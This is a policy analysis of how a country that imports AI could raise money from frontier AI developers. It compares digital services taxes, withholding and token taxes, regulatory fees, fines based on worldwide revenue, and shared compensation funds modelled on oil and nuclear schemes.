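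The case for taxing business customers anyway depends on how the country would otherwise raise the money, since taxes on wages or company profits also discourage useful activity. A 3 per cent tax is also small compared with the ordinary swings in the price of AI, but the economists' objection would be much more serious at 20 or 30 per cent.

### Withholding tax and the UN model

Article 12B of the UN model treaty would allow a withholding tax on "automated digital services", meaning services provided over a network with very little human involvement on the provider's side. Its examples include search engines, cloud computing and online advertising. Subscriptions and metered access to a model seem to fit the definition, so the article covers far more of the AI business than the British, French or Austrian taxes.

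The developer could choose to be taxed on a measure of its profit instead of paying the full 3 per cent, or €90m. Its local profit is calculated as its local revenue multiplied by its worldwide profit margin on these services, and 30 per cent of that profit is taxable. In the good year the margin is 20 per cent, which gives €600m of local profit and €180m of taxable profit. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, Country X collects €45m in the good year and nothing in the bad year.

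The developer would therefore choose the profit measure in both years. It would prefer the 3 per cent withholding tax only if its margin rose above 40 per cent. The option protects companies with low margins from an excessive charge, but because of it, Article 12B would give Country X much less certainty than a digital services tax at the same rate.

The tax is also easier to collect from businesses than from consumers. A bank that buys €10m of model access has accountants who can deduct €300,000 and send it to the tax office, but a student paying €20 a month by card cannot reasonably be expected to deduct 60 cents. For consumer sales, governments would have to ask card companies or app stores to deduct the tax, or require the developer to pay it.

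Countries would have to add Article 12B to their tax treaties one at a time, whereas the draft UN agreement on cross-border services could change many treaties at once. Negotiators are due to finish the agreement in 2027, but governments would still have to sign and ratify it, and it would not bind the United States. Governments will be able to tax American developers much sooner through a tax on sales that falls outside existing treaties.

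### Taxing AI revenue or tokens

Several Americans have proposed taxes specifically on AI, mostly to help workers who lose their jobs. Wossnig (2026) reports in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a levy of about 3 per cent on revenue from the use of models. On Anthropic's worldwide revenue of $33.2bn in the first nine months of 2026, the levy would have come to just under $1bn. The company's operating loss for the same period was about $1.26bn, so the levy would have increased that loss by nearly four-fifths if Anthropic had passed none of it on to customers.

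Amodei's levy is a digital services tax on a different list of services. Others want to tax tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal charge on each token, and Mallory McMorrow, a candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, included a "Token Tax" in a plan to protect workers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a bill in Congress would spend the proceeds on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a tax of 10 per cent on what customers pay for tokens, which amounts to a tax on revenue.

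In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) favour a surcharge on the use of models, collected at the point of sale. They argue that governments could enforce it through the systems they already use to oversee computing power. Such a charge would suit a market country because it does not require the developer to have an office or a data centre there.

A fixed tax per token is harder to maintain than a percentage of revenue because it does not adjust when prices change. Suppose the developer charges €5 for a million tokens and Country X sets its tax at 15 cents per million, which is 3 per cent of the price. Wossnig cites an estimate by the writer Dave Friedman that prices per token have been falling about two-hundredfold a year. After one such year, a million tokens would cost 2.5 cents and the tax would be six times the price. Parliament would have to keep changing the rate or tie it to the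 price, which would make it a tax on revenue.

The taxed unit can vary too, because each developer decides how its software splits text into tokens, as Friedman also pointed out. A developer that redesigned its software to fit the same text into 20 per cent fewer tokens would cut its tax by 20 per cent without changing anything that users notice. Text in many languages also takes more tokens than the same text in English, so two countries with the same rate could tax the same conversation differently. A critic quoted by Bloomberg Government doubted that an official could reliably identify a single token.

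Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* raises a broader objection to any special tax on AI. A tax that discourages people from using AI shrinks its own base, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. A 3 per cent levy is a poor way to slow the spread of AI, but Country X can accept that if it only wants money for supervision.

Taxing all tokens has one advantage for a country with many free users, because it would cover free use, which a levy on revenue misses. The sums would be small, though. If two million free users each used a million tokens a year, a tax of 15 cents per million tokens would raise €300,000. The developer might also respond by limiting free access in Country X, which would hurt the people least able to pay for a subscription.

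Governments could instead tax computing power. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, traces the idea to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal for a robot tax and argues that it overlooks economic costs. A simpler objection for Country X is that it would have nothing to tax if the developer's computers are abroad.

Ramzanali's catalogue lists 34 taxes. Ten fall on AI companies and their products, including a tax on AI revenue, a token tax and a digital services tax as separate options. The other 24 fall on data centres, chips, data, automation or the economy in general. He recommends none over the others. He wrote the list for American local, state and federal lawmakers, who can tax data centres, employers and shareholders as well as customers. A foreign developer may have only customers in Country X, so many of these taxes would raise little or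 nothing from the developer.

### A model of a country that imports AI

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, tried to find which taxes would still raise money after AI had taken over much of the economy. His simulation has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. Every payment by one of them goes to another, so money cannot appear or vanish. Over 600 periods, robots gradually replace routine workers, and AI replaces office and professional workers.

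In the model, robots and AI differ mainly in what their owners can earn. Anyone can build more robots, so competition pushes the return on them towards zero. The AI company owns something that competitors cannot easily copy, and it charges a quarter of the value produced in the part of the economy that uses AI. This income is an economic rent, a payment above what the owner would need to keep supplying the product. In the main version of the model, the owner is foreign, and the rent leaves the country as a licence fee equal to about 13 per cent of national output.

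Wossnig ran the same economy under different taxes. The results below are averages for the later, highly automated part of the simulation.

| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Foreign ownership of the country's capital at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on robots or AI | 0% | 69% |
| 15 per cent tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10 per cent levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30 per cent withholding tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
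| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

An ordinary tax on company profit collects almost nothing in this economy, because local businesses deduct the licence fee as a cost and competition has removed most of the profit that remains. The robot tax is easy to collect because the machines are in the country, but it doesn't apply to the licence fee. The AI levy and the withholding tax work because they apply to local customers' payments before the money reaches the owner abroad.

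The ownership figures depend on the foreign company using its licence fees to buy local businesses, and a tax leaves it with less to spend. Wossnig considers this effect on ownership more important than the revenue, but it is less certain. If the company instead takes all its income home as goods and services, its ownership of local capital falls from about 70 per cent to nothing. The country is still worse off, because investment and output are lower.

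The levy collects 3.7 per cent of output whether all of the computers are in the country or only a fifth of them, so moving servers abroad does not reduce the revenue. A common objection in the American debate, that taxing AI drives the business overseas, therefore has much less force against a British tax on sales to British customers, which both American and foreign providers would owe. The objection is stronger against a tax on American providers, whose customers could switch to foreign models.

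The company can still avoid some tax by changing where it records its income. In a version with both the levy and the withholding tax, tax revenue falls from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output as the company becomes better at booking the fee in a low-tax country. Wossnig concludes that the levy needs strong rules against this. A law that assigns each sale to the country where the customer uses the model would prevent most of the loss, although evidence of where the use happens is often poor.

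When the model lets the company respond to a tax on the rent by supplying less AI, output settles at about 78 per cent of its untaxed level, and the levy raises 5 to 25 per cent less than it would without that response. Revenue still rises with each increase in the levy up to 40 per cent, the highest rate tested. But the model caps how much damage the tax can do in each period, so it cannot show that a high rate is safe.

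### How much the model proves

The ranking of taxes follows largely from how Wossnig set up the economy. He assumed that a foreign company earns a large rent, that the rent is deductible from company profit, and that robots earn no rent. Under those assumptions, a profit tax and a robot tax could hardly have done well. The withholding result is close to simple multiplication, since 30 per cent of a fee worth 13.1 per cent of output is 3.9 per cent of output. The ranking stayed the same when he varied the AI company's share from 10 to 40 per cent, but that tests the effect of the rent's size, not whether the rent exists.

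The rates also make the taxes hard to compare. A 10 per cent levy that raises 3.7 per cent of output must apply to a base of about 37 per cent of output, almost three times the licence fee. Only about a third of its revenue therefore comes from the rent, and the rest comes from other AI income. A 3 per cent levy on the same base would raise about 1.1 per cent of output, whereas the British digital services tax now raises about 0.03 per cent. The 30 per cent withholding tax is well above what most treaties allow, as Wossnig says.

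The paper's summary lists token taxes among the taxes that largely miss the rent, but he acknowledges that the model contains no tokens, so this verdict is not a result of the simulation. A token tax on sales in Country X would take money from the foreign developer just as a revenue levy would, but the amount would diverge from the value of the service as prices changed.

The model also does not show who ultimately pays the levy. In it, the foreign company can supply less AI or book its income elsewhere, but it does not raise its markup to recover the tax. If Country X's firms paid the levy through higher prices, the country would be moving money from its businesses to its treasury, and the effect on foreign ownership would be much weaker than in the table.

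The rent is a forecast for a mature industry, whereas a levy today falls on companies that are mostly spending their investors' money. According to Wossnig, the leading developers do not expect to be consistently profitable until around 2029 or 2030, though Anthropic is aiming for a slightly earlier date. In other runs, he let the rent grow to a quarter of output, which raised untaxed foreign ownership to about 80 per cent, while the levy and withholding tax together kept it in the low forties. These runs show how much more a country might lose if AI companies gain pricing power, but not how likely that is.

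Wossnig makes a different recommendation for the United States, where the owners live. The rent stays in the country and makes its owners richer, so taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains can reach it. A British wealth tax cannot reach shareholders in San Francisco. This part of the argument depends less on the numbers, and it is why American proposals are a poor guide for Country X even when they use the same terms.

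He also considers competition as an alternative to tax. If free open models force the leading developers to cut their prices, Country X's businesses keep money that would otherwise have gone abroad, without a levy. But the treasury gets less. If competition reduced the invented developer's local sales from €3bn to €1bn, a 3 per cent levy would raise €30m instead of €90m, while the regulator might have more models to test.

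## Regulatory fees, thresholds and fines based on worldwide revenue

A 3 per cent levy would bring Country X €90m a year from the invented developer, three times the €30m that the country spends on supervising all frontier models. If the government wants to raise only enough to pay for supervision, it can charge the regulator's costs to the supervised companies. The EU and the UK already do this for online platforms, and New York and Illinois are about to do it for AI developers.

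Most of these laws use a company's worldwide revenue to decide who has to comply, to divide the regulator's costs or to set the maximum fine.

### The $500m test in American state laws

California, New York and Illinois all define a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year. The Californian law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the revenue of every company under common control and does not limit the total to AI, so a supermarket group that trained a frontier model could meet the revenue threshold through its grocery sales.

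Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500m have heavier duties, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* require more of these developers than California does.

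| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Main extra duties above $500m | Publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus registration and a fee | The same, plus registration and a fee; framework and yearly outside audit from 2028 |
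| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |

The threshold also determines whom the state can fine. In all three laws, the civil penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers. A company with revenue of $400m has to report a serious incident but faces no penalty under those clauses if it does not.

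None of the three states needs to know how much a developer sells within its borders. The law firm Crowell & Moring's guide *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means practically every major developer in the world. A threshold based on local sales would bring back the arguments about billing addresses and cloud resellers just to decide whether a company has to publish a safety plan.

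The test works less well for young companies. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was below $500m, so if these laws had been in force in 2025, it would have escaped the heavier duties for the whole year. Yet it was already one of the leading developers, and its revenue grew almost twelvefold that year. A laboratory that is funded by investors and has nothing to sell could stay below the threshold for longer, as could a company that gives its models away. Counting affiliates' revenue does not help much, because an investor with a minority stake usually doesn't control the company.

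New York's original test would have covered some of these companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators replaced that test, which was based on computing power, with California's revenue test. Aligning the two laws simplifies compliance, but a developer's spending on computing is a better indicator of what its next model might be able to do than its sales are.

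California must reconsider its definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. Among other things, the state's technology department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company meets them. Revenue is hard for outsiders to verify when a company is private. Country X could cover both public and private companies by applying its law to any developer that either earned more than €500m in the previous year or spent more than €500m on computing.

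### The first fees for AI regulators

California charges developers nothing for supervision. New York's financial regulator, which houses the new AI office, must recover all direct and indirect costs of administering the law from large frontier developers "in pro rata shares". Illinois will charge each developer its pro rata share of the estimated cost for the current year, plus any deficit from earlier years. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share.

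Neither law defines "pro rata". It could mean equal shares, or shares in proportion to revenue, users or the number of models. If four developers divided Country X's €30m equally, each would pay €7.5m. If they divided it in proportion to revenue, a developer with 40 per cent of their combined revenue would pay €12m and one with 2 per cent would pay €600,000. New York's office can settle this by regulation.

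New York's AI oversight office has few costs to divide so far. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time employee in September. By mid-November the office had opened registration, which large developers must complete by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The method of dividing costs will matter much more if the office expands to test models itself. Faivre and Cen note that governments often struggle to compete with private employers for AI specialists and that much of their oversight capacity is underfunded.

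### The EU's fee, based on users and capped by profit

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. The European Commission supervises those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges their providers a fee. If the Commission added an AI search service of that size to the services it supervises, which it could do, the provider would owe the fee too.

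Each year the Commission estimates its costs for the following year and divides them among the listed services in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU. The law limits each provider's fee to 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year. Some news reports, including The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025), mistakenly present this limit as the fee itself.

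A company that made a loss has no net income, so its maximum fee is zero. Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle* reports that Meta and TikTok objected that profitable companies bore a disproportionate burden while loss-making rivals with many users were exempt. The limit makes sense for a service like Wikipedia, which is on the EU's list and has a huge audience but little money. It makes much less sense for a company whose losses come from spending billions on growth.

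Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in court and won in September 2025, though on a narrower point related to the Commission's method for estimating user numbers. The Commission needed comparable figures, but the companies had counted their users in different ways and sometimes claimed confidentiality, so it made its own estimates with data from two market research firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It attached the method to each company's bill.

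In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could use one method to count users for every service and take its data from outside firms. The court noted that the fee depends on each service's number of users relative to the others, so a consistent count matters more than an exact one. But the law required the Commission to set out the method in a delegated act, a type of regulation on which it must consult national experts and to which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by attaching the method to the fee bills instead.

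The court annulled the bills but found no error in the duty to pay, so it kept them in effect while the Commission corrected the method. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025), the bills can stay in effect for at most 12 months after the judgments become final. Without an appeal, that period would have ended around 20 November 2026.

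The sums were small for companies of this size. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reported that Meta expected to owe €11m for 2024. Country X should expect developers to sue over amounts like this, so its parliament should put the counting method in the law or a formal regulation before the regulator sends any bills.

Counting users is also harder for AI than for a social network. Firms that track apps and websites can estimate how many people open a chatbot, but cannot count people who use the same model inside a bank's software or a travel app. Fees based on such estimates would fall mostly on developers with popular consumer products. A developer that sold metered access to companies might pay very little, even if its model handled more of the country's sensitive work.

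### The UK's fee, based on revenue

The British regulator Ofcom charges platforms and search services a fee for enforcing the Online Safety Act. According to Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025), the regulator divides its costs by the total qualifying worldwide revenue of all the companies that have to pay, then charges each company the resulting percentage of its own qualifying revenue, regardless of profit. The UK government's guidance requires total fees to cover but not exceed Ofcom's costs for the year, and Ofcom carries any surplus or shortfall into the next year.

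Only companies with at least £250m of qualifying worldwide revenue pay fees, and a company is exempt if less than £10m of its revenue relates to British users. The British technology minister supported the exemption in a 2025 letter to Ofcom (DSIT, *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*) as a way to encourage companies to enter the UK market without owing fees while they establish themselves.

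More than 40 providers submitted notifications for the first charging year, 2026/27, and Ofcom sent the first invoices in October 2026. Ofcom had earlier indicated a rate of 0.02 to 0.03 per cent of qualifying revenue, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026). At 0.025 per cent, a company with £10bn of qualifying revenue would owe £2.5m.

Part 6 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) lets Ofcom define "qualifying" revenue, and Ofcom counts only worldwide revenue from the parts of a service where people may encounter search results, pornography or content posted by other users. If the invented developer earned £400m a year from an AI search engine and the rest of its revenue from services outside the Act, it would pay the same rate on only the £400m, for a fee of £100,000.

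This narrower base is fairer than charging for unrelated businesses, but to calculate it companies have to split the revenue from bundled products, as they do for the British digital services tax. Ofcom suggests asking whether the company would have earned the money without the regulated part. After the first round, Ofcom published reminders because some providers had not explained their figures or supplied the evidence it recommended.

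Ofcom also lets companies count sales through partners gross or net, whichever they ordinarily use in their accounts. Two developers with the same €1bn of customer spending could therefore report revenue of €1bn and €200m, as they could under a levy. But at 0.025 per cent they would pay only €250,000 and €50,000, a difference that may be too small to justify separate accounting rules.

Fees for 2026/27 are based on revenue from 2024. That delay is reasonable for a mature platform but would cause more trouble for AI developers. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in all of 2024, so with the same delay it would pay an AI fee as if it were still a small company. Country X could instead base its fee on revenue from the latest four quarters.

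The British exemption also ends abruptly. Suppose a foreign platform has £60bn of qualifying revenue but £10m from British users, just enough to lose the exemption. At 0.025 per cent its fee would be £15m, more than it earns from those users. Few companies have such lopsided sales, but Country X could avoid the problem by limiting each fee to, say, 1 per cent of local revenue.

### What each method would charge an AI developer

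Suppose Country X charges its €30m budget to four frontier developers that together have €150bn in worldwide revenue and ten million monthly users in the country. The invented developer has €60bn of that revenue and three million of those users. Its net income, which the EU method uses, is €12bn in the good year.

| Method | Share before any limit | Fee after the good year | Fee after the loss year |
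|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue, as in the UK | 40% | €12m | €12m |
| Local users, limited to 0.05% of worldwide net income, as in the EU | 30% | €6m | Nothing |
| Equal shares | 25% | €7.5m | €7.5m |

Under the EU method the developer's share is €9m, but the limit reduces it to €6m after the good year and to zero after the loss year. The other developers or the country's taxpayers have to pay the rest. If all four developers made losses, the regulator would collect nothing but would have just as many models to test. The independent developers are close to this position in reality. Anthropic's net loss in 2025 would have reduced its 2026 fee to zero.

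Faivre and Cen argue that charging the AI sector would give regulators a steady income. Unlike a fee based on profit, the British method provides this. The €12m fee is only 0.4 per cent of the developer's sales in Country X, so there is little reason to waive it in a bad year.

Worldwide revenue is a convenient way to divide the cost because officials can often take the figures from audited accounts. But it can place the cost on the wrong company. Suppose another of the four developers also has €60bn of worldwide revenue but sells only €300m in Country X. It would also pay €12m, or 4 per cent of its local sales. If the four developers' local revenue totals €7.5bn and the regulator divides its costs by local revenue instead, that developer's fee falls to €1.2m. The invented developer still pays €12m, since its €3bn is also 40 per cent of the local total.

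Local revenue is the better base if the regulator can get reasonable figures for it. Mistakes would cost much less than under a levy, because the fees total €30m whatever the companies report. If the invented developer hid a tenth of its local sales, its fee would fall by €750,000 and the other developers would make up the difference. Under a 3 per cent levy, hiding the same sales would save it €9m, and the treasury would lose that money.

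Where local revenue figures are poor, worldwide revenue is an acceptable basis for a fee that only recovers the cost of supervision, although fees from many countries would add up. It would be hard to defend as the basis for a tax that raises more than that cost.

### Maximum fines

The American state laws use worldwide revenue to decide which developers they can fine, but set maximum penalties in fixed sums. Anthropic took in $1m about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a maximum of $1m for a first violation is unlikely to affect its decisions much. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's law originally allowed $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones, before legislators cut these maximums to $1m and $3m.

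The EU's AI Act sets its maximum fines as a share of turnover, the European term for revenue. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15m, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on models, refuses to supply information, or denies the Commission access to a model that it wants to evaluate.

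Article 99 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems and the companies that use them. National authorities can impose fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or €35m, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring or harmful manipulation. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine under Article 101 by early December 2026, and any case it has opened would be only a few months old.

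If Country X copied the 3 per cent maximum, it could fine the invented developer €1.8bn, or 60 per cent of its €3bn in annual local sales. A 7 per cent maximum would allow a fine of €4.2bn, which is more than those sales.

Deterrence is the main argument for such a high maximum. Developers decide once, for all countries, how to test a model, so they profit worldwide from testing it less. Suppose the developer could gain €400m in profit by skipping two months of safety tests and releasing a model early. If Country X could fine it only 3 per cent of local sales, or €90m, the early release would be profitable even if the developer were certain to get caught. With a maximum of €1.8bn, the early release would lose money on average if the chance of the full fine exceeded about 22 per cent.

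The argument against a fine based on worldwide revenue is that it can be disproportionate. The breach may have done little harm in Country X, where the developer makes €600m of profit in the good year and none in the bad one. A €1.8bn fine would equal three good years' profit there, and the developer might leave the country instead of paying. For a group like Google's, worldwide revenue also includes advertising and other businesses unrelated to the breach.

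Turnover from the previous year is also an unstable measure for companies that grow this fast. If "previous" refers to the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, a fine on Anthropic in December 2026 would be capped at 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue, or about $138m. A month later, the cap would be based on 2026 revenue and would be at least $1bn for the same conduct. Both the company and the Commission would therefore have a reason to care about the date of the decision.

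The UK instead bases its maximum fine on a narrower measure of revenue. According to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025), Ofcom uses the same definition of qualifying worldwide revenue for both fees and maximum fines. The Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 per cent of that revenue or £18m, whichever is higher. If the Act covered only the hypothetical developer's search engine, which earns £400m, the maximum fine would be £40m.

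Using one definition of revenue for both fees and fines also gives companies an extra reason to report a low figure. At a fee rate of 0.025 per cent, leaving out £1bn of revenue saves only £250,000 in fees, but it lowers the maximum fine by £100m. A regulator that sets the fee should therefore check the revenue figures more carefully than the fee alone would justify.

Fines are typically below the maximum. Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2bn in 2023, about 1 per cent of its yearly revenue, under a law that allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. The AI Act likewise requires the Commission to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. This partly answers the objection about proportionality, but the regulator still has wide discretion, and a company that could be fined anything from zero to €1.8bn cannot plan for the amount.

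EU competition law offers a more predictable method of setting fines. The Commission starts with up to 30 per cent of the sales in Europe that the breach affected and multiplies that by the number of years the breach lasted. It can then raise the fine for very large companies, or to exceed what the company gained from the breach, but the fine cannot be more than 10 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover.

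Country X could use the same approach with a 3 per cent maximum. For a serious breach that lasted a year and affected all of the developer's local sales, the regulator might start at 10 per cent of those sales, or €300m. If the developer had gained €400m by skipping the tests, the regulator could raise the fine above that. For a report that arrived a few weeks late, it might start at 0.1 per cent, or €3m.

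## Safety and compensation funds that several countries share

Supervision fees pay the regulator's staff and fines usually go to the treasury, so they do little for people whom a frontier model has already harmed. Victims can sue the developer, but they have to prove that its model caused their loss, and even if they win, the developer may be bankrupt or own nothing in their country. A compensation fund can pay victims sooner and then try to recover the money from the developer.

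A shared fund matters most to a country where the developer sells little. A 3 per cent levy on local sales of €10m would raise €300,000 a year, far too little to cover an accident that costs €500m. Such a country needs to draw out far more than anyone there has paid in, so the fund needs separate rules for contributions and payments. Treaties on oil spills and nuclear accidents already separate the two.

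### How oil importers pay for spills

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) compensate victims of tanker spills in their member states. The shipowner pays first, whether or not anybody was at fault. According to *IOPC Funds*, a page from the Mediterranean's marine pollution centre, REMPEC, the owner can normally limit its liability to an amount based on the ship's tonnage, which an insurer guarantees. The 1992 Fund covers losses above that amount. IOPC Funds' *Text of Conventions* (2025) gives the maximum for one spill as SDR 203m, including the shipowner's part. The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account and was worth about £1.02 in December 2025. For countries that join an optional Supplementary Fund, the maximum is SDR 750m.

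The international oil pollution compensation fund gets its money from mandatory contributions, paid directly by any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year (IOPC Funds, 2025). The oil's origin does not matter, so exporting countries do not have to join for the fund to work.

Each year the fund charges a small amount per tonne of oil for its running costs and for the first SDR 4m of each spill. It raises the rest separately for each large spill, from companies that received oil in the year before the spill. In June 2024 a dredger collided with the tanker Marine Honour in Singapore, and the fund has since charged £45m for that spill. A refinery that received 10 million tonnes a year would owe about £55,000 as its latest general contribution and about £304,000 for the Marine Honour. The fund returns any surplus.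 It charged £118m for the Erika spill of 1999 and later paid back £51.2m.

The fund also pays when nobody else can. In February 2024 the barge Gulfstream capsized and sank off Tobago. It had no insurer, and investigators still do not know for certain who owned it. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Trinidad and Tobago among 38 member states that received no contributing oil in 2024. Yet by the end of 2025 the fund had paid at least TT$29.8m (about $4.4m) for clean-up and other losses from the spill. An AI fund would likewise have to cover losses in a country with few paying customers.

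Small accidents can produce many claims. The Princess Empress, a tanker of only 508 gross tonnes, sank in the Philippines in 2023. The fund and the ship's insurer have registered 40,842 claims, mostly from the fishing industry, and had paid 36,873 by the end of 2025. That record is encouraging for an AI fund, because a wave of AI fraud might also leave tens of thousands of people with modest losses.

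### Missing reports and unpaid bills

The fund relies on governments to report who received oil and how much. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic had not submitted one in 26 years. The missing reports affect the fund's income less than these figures suggest. IOPC Funds' *Submission of Oil Reports* (2025) estimates that the reports received by October covered 97 per cent of the expected oil, and that 17 of the late states had no oil to declare.

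If a state falls two years behind with its reports, or its companies fall two years behind with their payments, the fund assesses any claim from that state's government but postpones payment. The postponement does not apply to private victims. The fund can also bill companies based on estimates, and in 2025 its staff began systematically checking reports against commercial trade data. In November 2025, the members extended the postponement to governments whose failure to report has cost the fund money (IOPC Funds, 2025). One delegation objected that the treaties do not allow the fund to defer any valid claim.

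Sanctions can prevent contributors from paying into a shared fund even if they want to. Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* describes one such case, and an AI fund with both American and Chinese developers could easily have the same problem.

The larger contributors also complain about their share. Companies in India received 17 per cent of the contributing oil in 2024. India's *Review of 1992 Civil Liability and Fund Conventions* (2025) argues that ten countries provide nearly 73 per cent of the money while the benefits are global. India proposed a conference to revise the treaty, then withdrew the paper on the first day of the November meeting and asked to discuss it later. The Supplementary Fund partly addressed this complaint with a rule, which lapsed in 2010, that no country's companies would pay more than 20 per cent of the total. Companies in Japan received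 almost 32 per cent of the oil in 2005, so companies elsewhere made up the difference.

### Contributions by reactor capacity

In the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, governments pay instead of companies. The country where the accident happens first provides compensation under its own law. If that runs out, all the member governments contribute by a formula:

Contribution = 300 × C + 10% × (300 × T) × u

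C is the country's reactor capacity in megawatts of heat, T is the total capacity of all members, and u is the country's share of the members' combined United Nations assessments, which roughly reflect ability to pay. The result is in SDRs. A country with 30,000 of the members' 600,000 megawatts and 4 per cent of their assessments would owe SDR 9m for its reactors and SDR 720,000 for the part based on assessments.

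More than 90 per cent of the money therefore comes from countries in proportion to their reactors. In January 2026 the twelve members agreed to stop charging countries without reactors. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) calculates that the fund would lose only SDR 3,756, because only Benin and Montenegro would stop paying. The British government supports the change because it removes a reason for other countries to stay out. The change takes effect only when all twelve have ratified it.

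The convention also limits how much the country with the reactor can take. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, half of the shared money is available for damage in any member country and the other half only for cross-border damage. The Brussels Supplementary Convention, a mainly European scheme, uses a different formula for contributions to its shared €300m. Each country's contribution is based 35 per cent on its GDP and 65 per cent on its nuclear capacity (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022).

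### Paying after the accident

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 raises most of its compensation money only after an accident. *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), explains that each reactor site must carry $500m of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158m per reactor. Together the two layers provide about $15.5bn. No accident has required money from the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71m.

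This arrangement lets companies keep the money until it is needed, but victims may have to wait for compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that an owner pays at most $24.7m per reactor a year, so collecting the full charge would take more than six years.

It would also be riskier with four developers than with 95 reactors. Suppose the four owe €1bn after an accident, split in proportion to their worldwide revenue. The invented developer, with 40 per cent of the revenue, would owe €400m. If a developer with 20 per cent caused the accident and went bankrupt, the invented developer would owe €500m. A bad enough accident might also frighten the investors that all the loss-making developers depend on.

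The oil fund's combination of the two methods would suit AI better. It keeps working capital, £19m for 2026, and bills contributors for the rest when a large spill occurs. An AI fund could collect €100m in advance and up to €900m afterwards. The hypothetical developer would pay €40m in advance and at most another €360m afterwards if all four developers were still solvent.

### Canada's charge on streaming services

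In June 2024 Canada's broadcasting regulator ordered large online streaming services to pay 5 per cent of their Canadian revenue into funds for Canadian film, television, music and news. The order covered services that had at least C$25m a year in Canadian revenue and no link to a Canadian broadcaster. The regulator expected it to raise about C$200m a year. A similar charge in Country X would cost the invented developer €150m.

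Amazon, Apple and Spotify challenged the order, and in December 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal suspended their payments while it considered the case. They had argued that they could not get the money back if they won, because the funds would already have spent it. The US Trade Representative also criticised the law behind the order in its 2025 report on foreign trade barriers.

An AI fund could avoid the first problem by holding disputed contributions in a separate account until the courts rule. The trade complaint is harder to avoid, but a fund that pays injured people in many countries looks much less like protection for local industry than one that pays local film producers.

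| Scheme | Who pays in | How it divides the cost | Who may draw out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 oil fund | Large receivers of oil in member states | Tonnes received by sea | Victims in member states |
| Nuclear convention | Member governments | Mostly reactor capacity | Victims in member states, with half reserved for damage across borders |
| Price-Anderson | American reactor owners | Equally per reactor | Members of the public harmed by a reactor accident |
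| Canadian streaming funds | Large streaming services | 5 per cent of Canadian revenue | Canadian producers and news organisations |

### What could replace tonnes of oil?

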